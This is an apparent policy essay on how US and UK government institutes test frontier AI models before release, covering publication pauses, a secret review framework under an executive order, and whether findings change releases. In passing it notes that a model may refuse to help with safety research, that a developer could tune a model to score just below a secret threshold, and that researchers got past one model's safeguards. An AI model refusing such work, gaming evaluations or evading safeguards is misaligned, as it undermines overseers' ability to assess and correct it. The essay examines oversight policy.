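| US first, release date fixed | 10 days | 4 days | Day 14 |
| US first, full time for both | 14 days | 14 days | Day 28 |

When the release date is fixed, the second tester loses the most. The UK institute was able to run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days. But GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so four days would fit only two such runs one after another, though the institute could have run several at once.

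Testing in sequence would also make it harder for the institutes to help each other. In 2024 they discussed methods and findings while both had access to the model. If the US institute finished first, it could tell the UK institute how it had fixed a fault in its agent, but it could not use anything the UK institute discovered later unless it regained access.

The second tester could read the first tester's findings and spend its time on whatever they left out, which should make the two less likely to miss the same problems. This would require the US institute to share its findings promptly, including any from classified tests, and the UK institute to have enough time left to act on them.

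## Who sees the results and whether they affect release

In 2024 the institutes gave their findings to the developers before release and to everyone else weeks later. NIST published the results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 28 days after Anthropic released the model, and those for o1 on December 18, 13 days after release. In the meantime, the developers' own documents did not include the results. Anthropic only mentioned the joint tests in its model card, and OpenAI wrote that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report".

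The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so neither developer was breaking a promise. The institutes published voluntarily, and a later administration could decide not to.

### What an outsider could check in 2024

The institutes gave no opinion in their announcements on whether either model was safe to release. They called their findings preliminary and said the comparisons with reference models were meant only to show relative improvement. They also warned that the safeguard results for Claude were not enough on their own to determine the model's risks.

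An outsider could rerun public tests such as Cybench and LAB-Bench on the released models, but for o1 this would not have checked the institutes' scores, because the institutes had tested an early version and made no claims about any other. OpenAI ran its own dangerous capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, then improved how well the model followed formats and instructions, and judged that its earlier results still applied. The public o1 was therefore a third version, and a different Cybench score on it would not have shown that anyone had made a mistake.

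The UK institute's private tasks were harder to check, since outsiders could only look for contradictions in the published figures. This can still reveal errors, such as the impossible score of 36% for o1 on apprentice-level hacking tasks. NIST's announcement, last updated in February 2025, gives the same figure.

The UK institute withheld the findings of its biology tests on both models and gave no reason in either announcement, so there were no results to check.

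### Which findings have become public since

Developers now report some government findings in their system cards, but not consistently.

| Model | Government tester and subject | Findings made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Both institutes, four areas | In the institutes' own report, without UK biology |
| o1, 2024 | Both institutes, three areas | In the institutes' own report, without UK biology |
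| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | CAISI, biology | None, though Anthropic described the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | UK institute, alignment | Yes, with figures |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK institute, attacks outside the limits of a test | In OpenAI's system card, with figures |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK institute, Zero Energy | In the institute's own report, about three months after release |

The public has seen numbers for most of the UK institute's findings but not for CAISI's findings on Claude Opus 4.5. This may be partly because biology findings are more sensitive than findings about whether a model refuses to help with safety research.

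When a finding appears only in a system card, the developer decides how much of it to include. OpenAI published results that made GPT-6 Astra look bad, which is some evidence that it wasn't selecting only the good ones. But Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has no section on testing by the UK institute, and readers can't tell from the card whether the institute tested the model.

### The US institute stops publishing

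In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story, and the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the story as dated June 9.

The Associated Press has since confirmed that the institute stopped publishing its research. Its November story, which ABC News carried, also reported that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. The evidence that officials ordered the halt still comes mainly from the Journal's unnamed sources.

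The pause may not have been complete. The two institutes published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, probably after the order to stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) still used Kimi K2.7 for comparison on June 30. An exception for Chinese models would make political sense, because a report on their weaknesses does not embarrass an American company.

The institute is also poorly placed to resist pressure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. According to ABC News, critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that working more closely with the White House could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would have trouble noticing if findings had been altered or muted.

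### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review of new models works as follows:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified way of measuring a model's hacking ability. They also set the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
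2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

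Every step is voluntary for the developer, and this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. The process covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in the new process.

The order made the measurements and the threshold secret, but not the framework that sets the rules for how companies take part, so many observers expected to read it. A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete and that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited sources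 who said that only participating companies would see the details. It was not even clear whether allied governments could become trusted partners, which mattered a few weeks later when the White House asked developers to hold back models from the UK institute.

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on September 10. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

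The refusal came in a letter dated October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an attached index of 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within the government.

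The claim that the framework is classified fits poorly with the official's remark in August, which implied it was not. The government may have classified it later, or classified only the passages about the threshold. The exemption for internal communications also seems hard to apply to rules that officials reviewed with companies on August 4, unless the version in the index is an earlier draft. The framework was still secret in early November, and a court may have to settle these questions.

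### Whether a government finding has changed a release

Nothing published about Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 shows that the joint tests affected either release. OpenAI's rule for deploying o1 depended on its own ratings of the model and did not formally use the institutes' scores. The institutes' feedback could have helped in smaller ways. They had trouble with the formatting of o1's output, and OpenAI improved the model's format-following shortly before release, but OpenAI does not connect the two and had plenty of other reasons to fix this.

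In 2025, government testers found flaws that developers then fixed, but the known fixes changed safeguards, not release decisions. Two interventions in the summer of 2026 were more serious.

#### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released these two models on June 9, 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to disable both models for everyone (see also Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government lifted the controls on June 30.

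This drastically affected availability, but it came after release, and a government test did not prompt it. By Anthropic's account, officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides disagree about how serious that was. Anthropic says the method only gave access to routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the method gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A published government test could have helped settle the question.

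CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them. The only public account of its conclusions comes from Anthropic, which writes that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That summary may be accurate, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in a favourable one, and CAISI had reportedly been told three weeks earlier not to publish a summary of its own.

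#### GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. Officials had already been able to preview the model.

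CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI's technical staff were in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9, about two weeks after the request became public. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying the law required no permission and that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies".

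This is the closest any known case comes to a government assessment changing a release. The government had a view of what the model could do and asked for a narrower launch, and the company complied. But nobody has published the assessment. OpenAI said the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach the Critical level for hacking in the company's own framework, according to Fortune (2026). The government may have found something OpenAI had missed, used a lower threshold, or wanted more time. These explanations have different implications for the value of a second test, and outsiders cannot tell which is correct.

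The executive order allows companies to refuse such a request. But OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some test results could help an attacker. If an institute announced that a particular public model was unusually good at one step of making a biological weapon, it would tell people which model to use. Publishing a working method of getting past a model's safeguards could also help an attacker, at least until the developer has blocked it.

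Published test questions can also end up in training data, which is partly why the UK institute kept most of its 2024 hacking tasks private. Keeping a threshold secret has a similar advantage, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model until it scored just below it.

Another risk is that companies stop cooperating. Access to unreleased models is voluntary, and a developer that expects a damaging report may share less, or share it later. The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, presumably to reduce this risk. The Congressional Research Service is also concerned that federal systems full of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

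These are good reasons to protect questions, transcripts, and model details, but much weaker reasons to withhold scores. The 2024 reports gave the UK institute's results on its private hacking tasks, along with the number of tasks and their difficulty, without revealing the tasks. Delaying publication can be enough for most findings that are dangerous only until someone fixes the problem. I think withholding a result is still defensible when it shows a dangerous ability in a model that is already public and that nobody can fix quickly.

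The concern about cooperation is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is weak. Anthropic continued to work with both institutes after they published high jailbreak rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. Still, these two companies have worked with the institutes the longest, and newer participants may be less comfortable with bad publicity.

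### Reasons for publication

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House in June 2026 to let CAISI publish again where possible. He argues in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers and evaluators, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wants the NSA's classified work to continue alongside CAISI's public research, which suggests that the two are easier to combine than the pause implied.

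Publication also lets other people find mistakes, such as o1's impossible 36%. An official given that figure in a private briefing would probably have no reason to check it and might base a decision on it.

Publishing results can also save work. Because the UK institute never published its 2024 biology findings, an outside group planning a biology test of o1 could not know whether it would be repeating the institute's work. Governments can solve this problem among themselves by sharing results privately, but that doesn't help universities or evaluators without a government contact. Publishing only the subject and method of each test would solve much of the problem while revealing very little.

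Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Next Web argues that secret measurements, a secret threshold and a 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Companies in the scheme have some private influence, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Smaller developers outside it have to guess whether the rules might apply to them.

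### Why a secret test is not a public check

A test can be very useful to a government even if the results stay secret. Officials can warn power grid operators, ask a company to slow down, or prepare for attacks. But the public usually sees only whether the company releases the model.

How much that tells them depends on what officials do with bad news. Take the same figures as in the earlier example of false alarms: 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Let *q* be the chance that officials get a release stopped after the test raises an alarm. Someone who knows that the government tested a model, and sees the company release it, should then estimate the chance that it is dangerous as:

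P(dangerous, given release) = 0.1(1 − 0.8*q*) / [0.1(1 − 0.8*q*) + 0.9(1 − 0.1*q*)]

The numerator is the share of all models that are dangerous and still released, and the denominator is the share of all models that are released.

| What the public knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about any test | 10% |
| Secret test, officials never stop a release | 10% |
| Secret test, officials stop half of flagged releases | 6.6% |
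| Secret test, officials stop every flagged release | 2.4% |
| Published test, no alarm | 2.4% |
| Published test, alarm | 47% |

A secret test reassures the public as much as a published one only if people can be sure that officials would act on every alarm. The White House holds that companies alone decide on releases, which, taken literally, makes *q* zero. The GPT-5.6 case suggests that the real figure is higher, at least for hacking, but one case is not enough to estimate it. People can learn even less from a release if they don't know which models the government has tested.

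The last row matters most for accountability. If a company releases a model despite a worrying test result, customers, journalists and legislators can ask why if the result was published. If it was kept secret, they can't tell the release from one that followed a clean test.

The Associated Press compares AI testing to car crash tests, which work as a public check because American regulators run them, analyse the data and share it with the public. The comparison has limits, because some findings about AI models would be useful to criminals, while crash test results don't help anyone cause a crash. It fits best for results such as the 2024 scores, most of which showed models doing no better than ones already on the market.

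### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would keep the measurements classified. One is to use outside assessors from government-funded research centres. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services that private companies ask to sell to the government.

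Such an assessor could make the government's information more reliable, but the public would not see the result. People would have to trust both the assessor and the NSA, though that is easier than trusting the NSA alone if the assessor is free to object and someone outside the process hears the objection.

The other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether a hospital network, a bank or a foreign testing institute should qualify. With public criteria, a rejected organisation could argue its case, and favouritism would be easier to spot. The criteria would not reveal how to attack a system, so the usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply.

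The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require testing before release for certain models, and a draft bill that would set out frameworks for transparency and security testing. Mandatory testing would remove the worry that companies might withdraw, which is one of the main arguments for keeping results secret. It would not by itself make results public, so a law meant to provide a public check would also have to specify what testers must publish and when.
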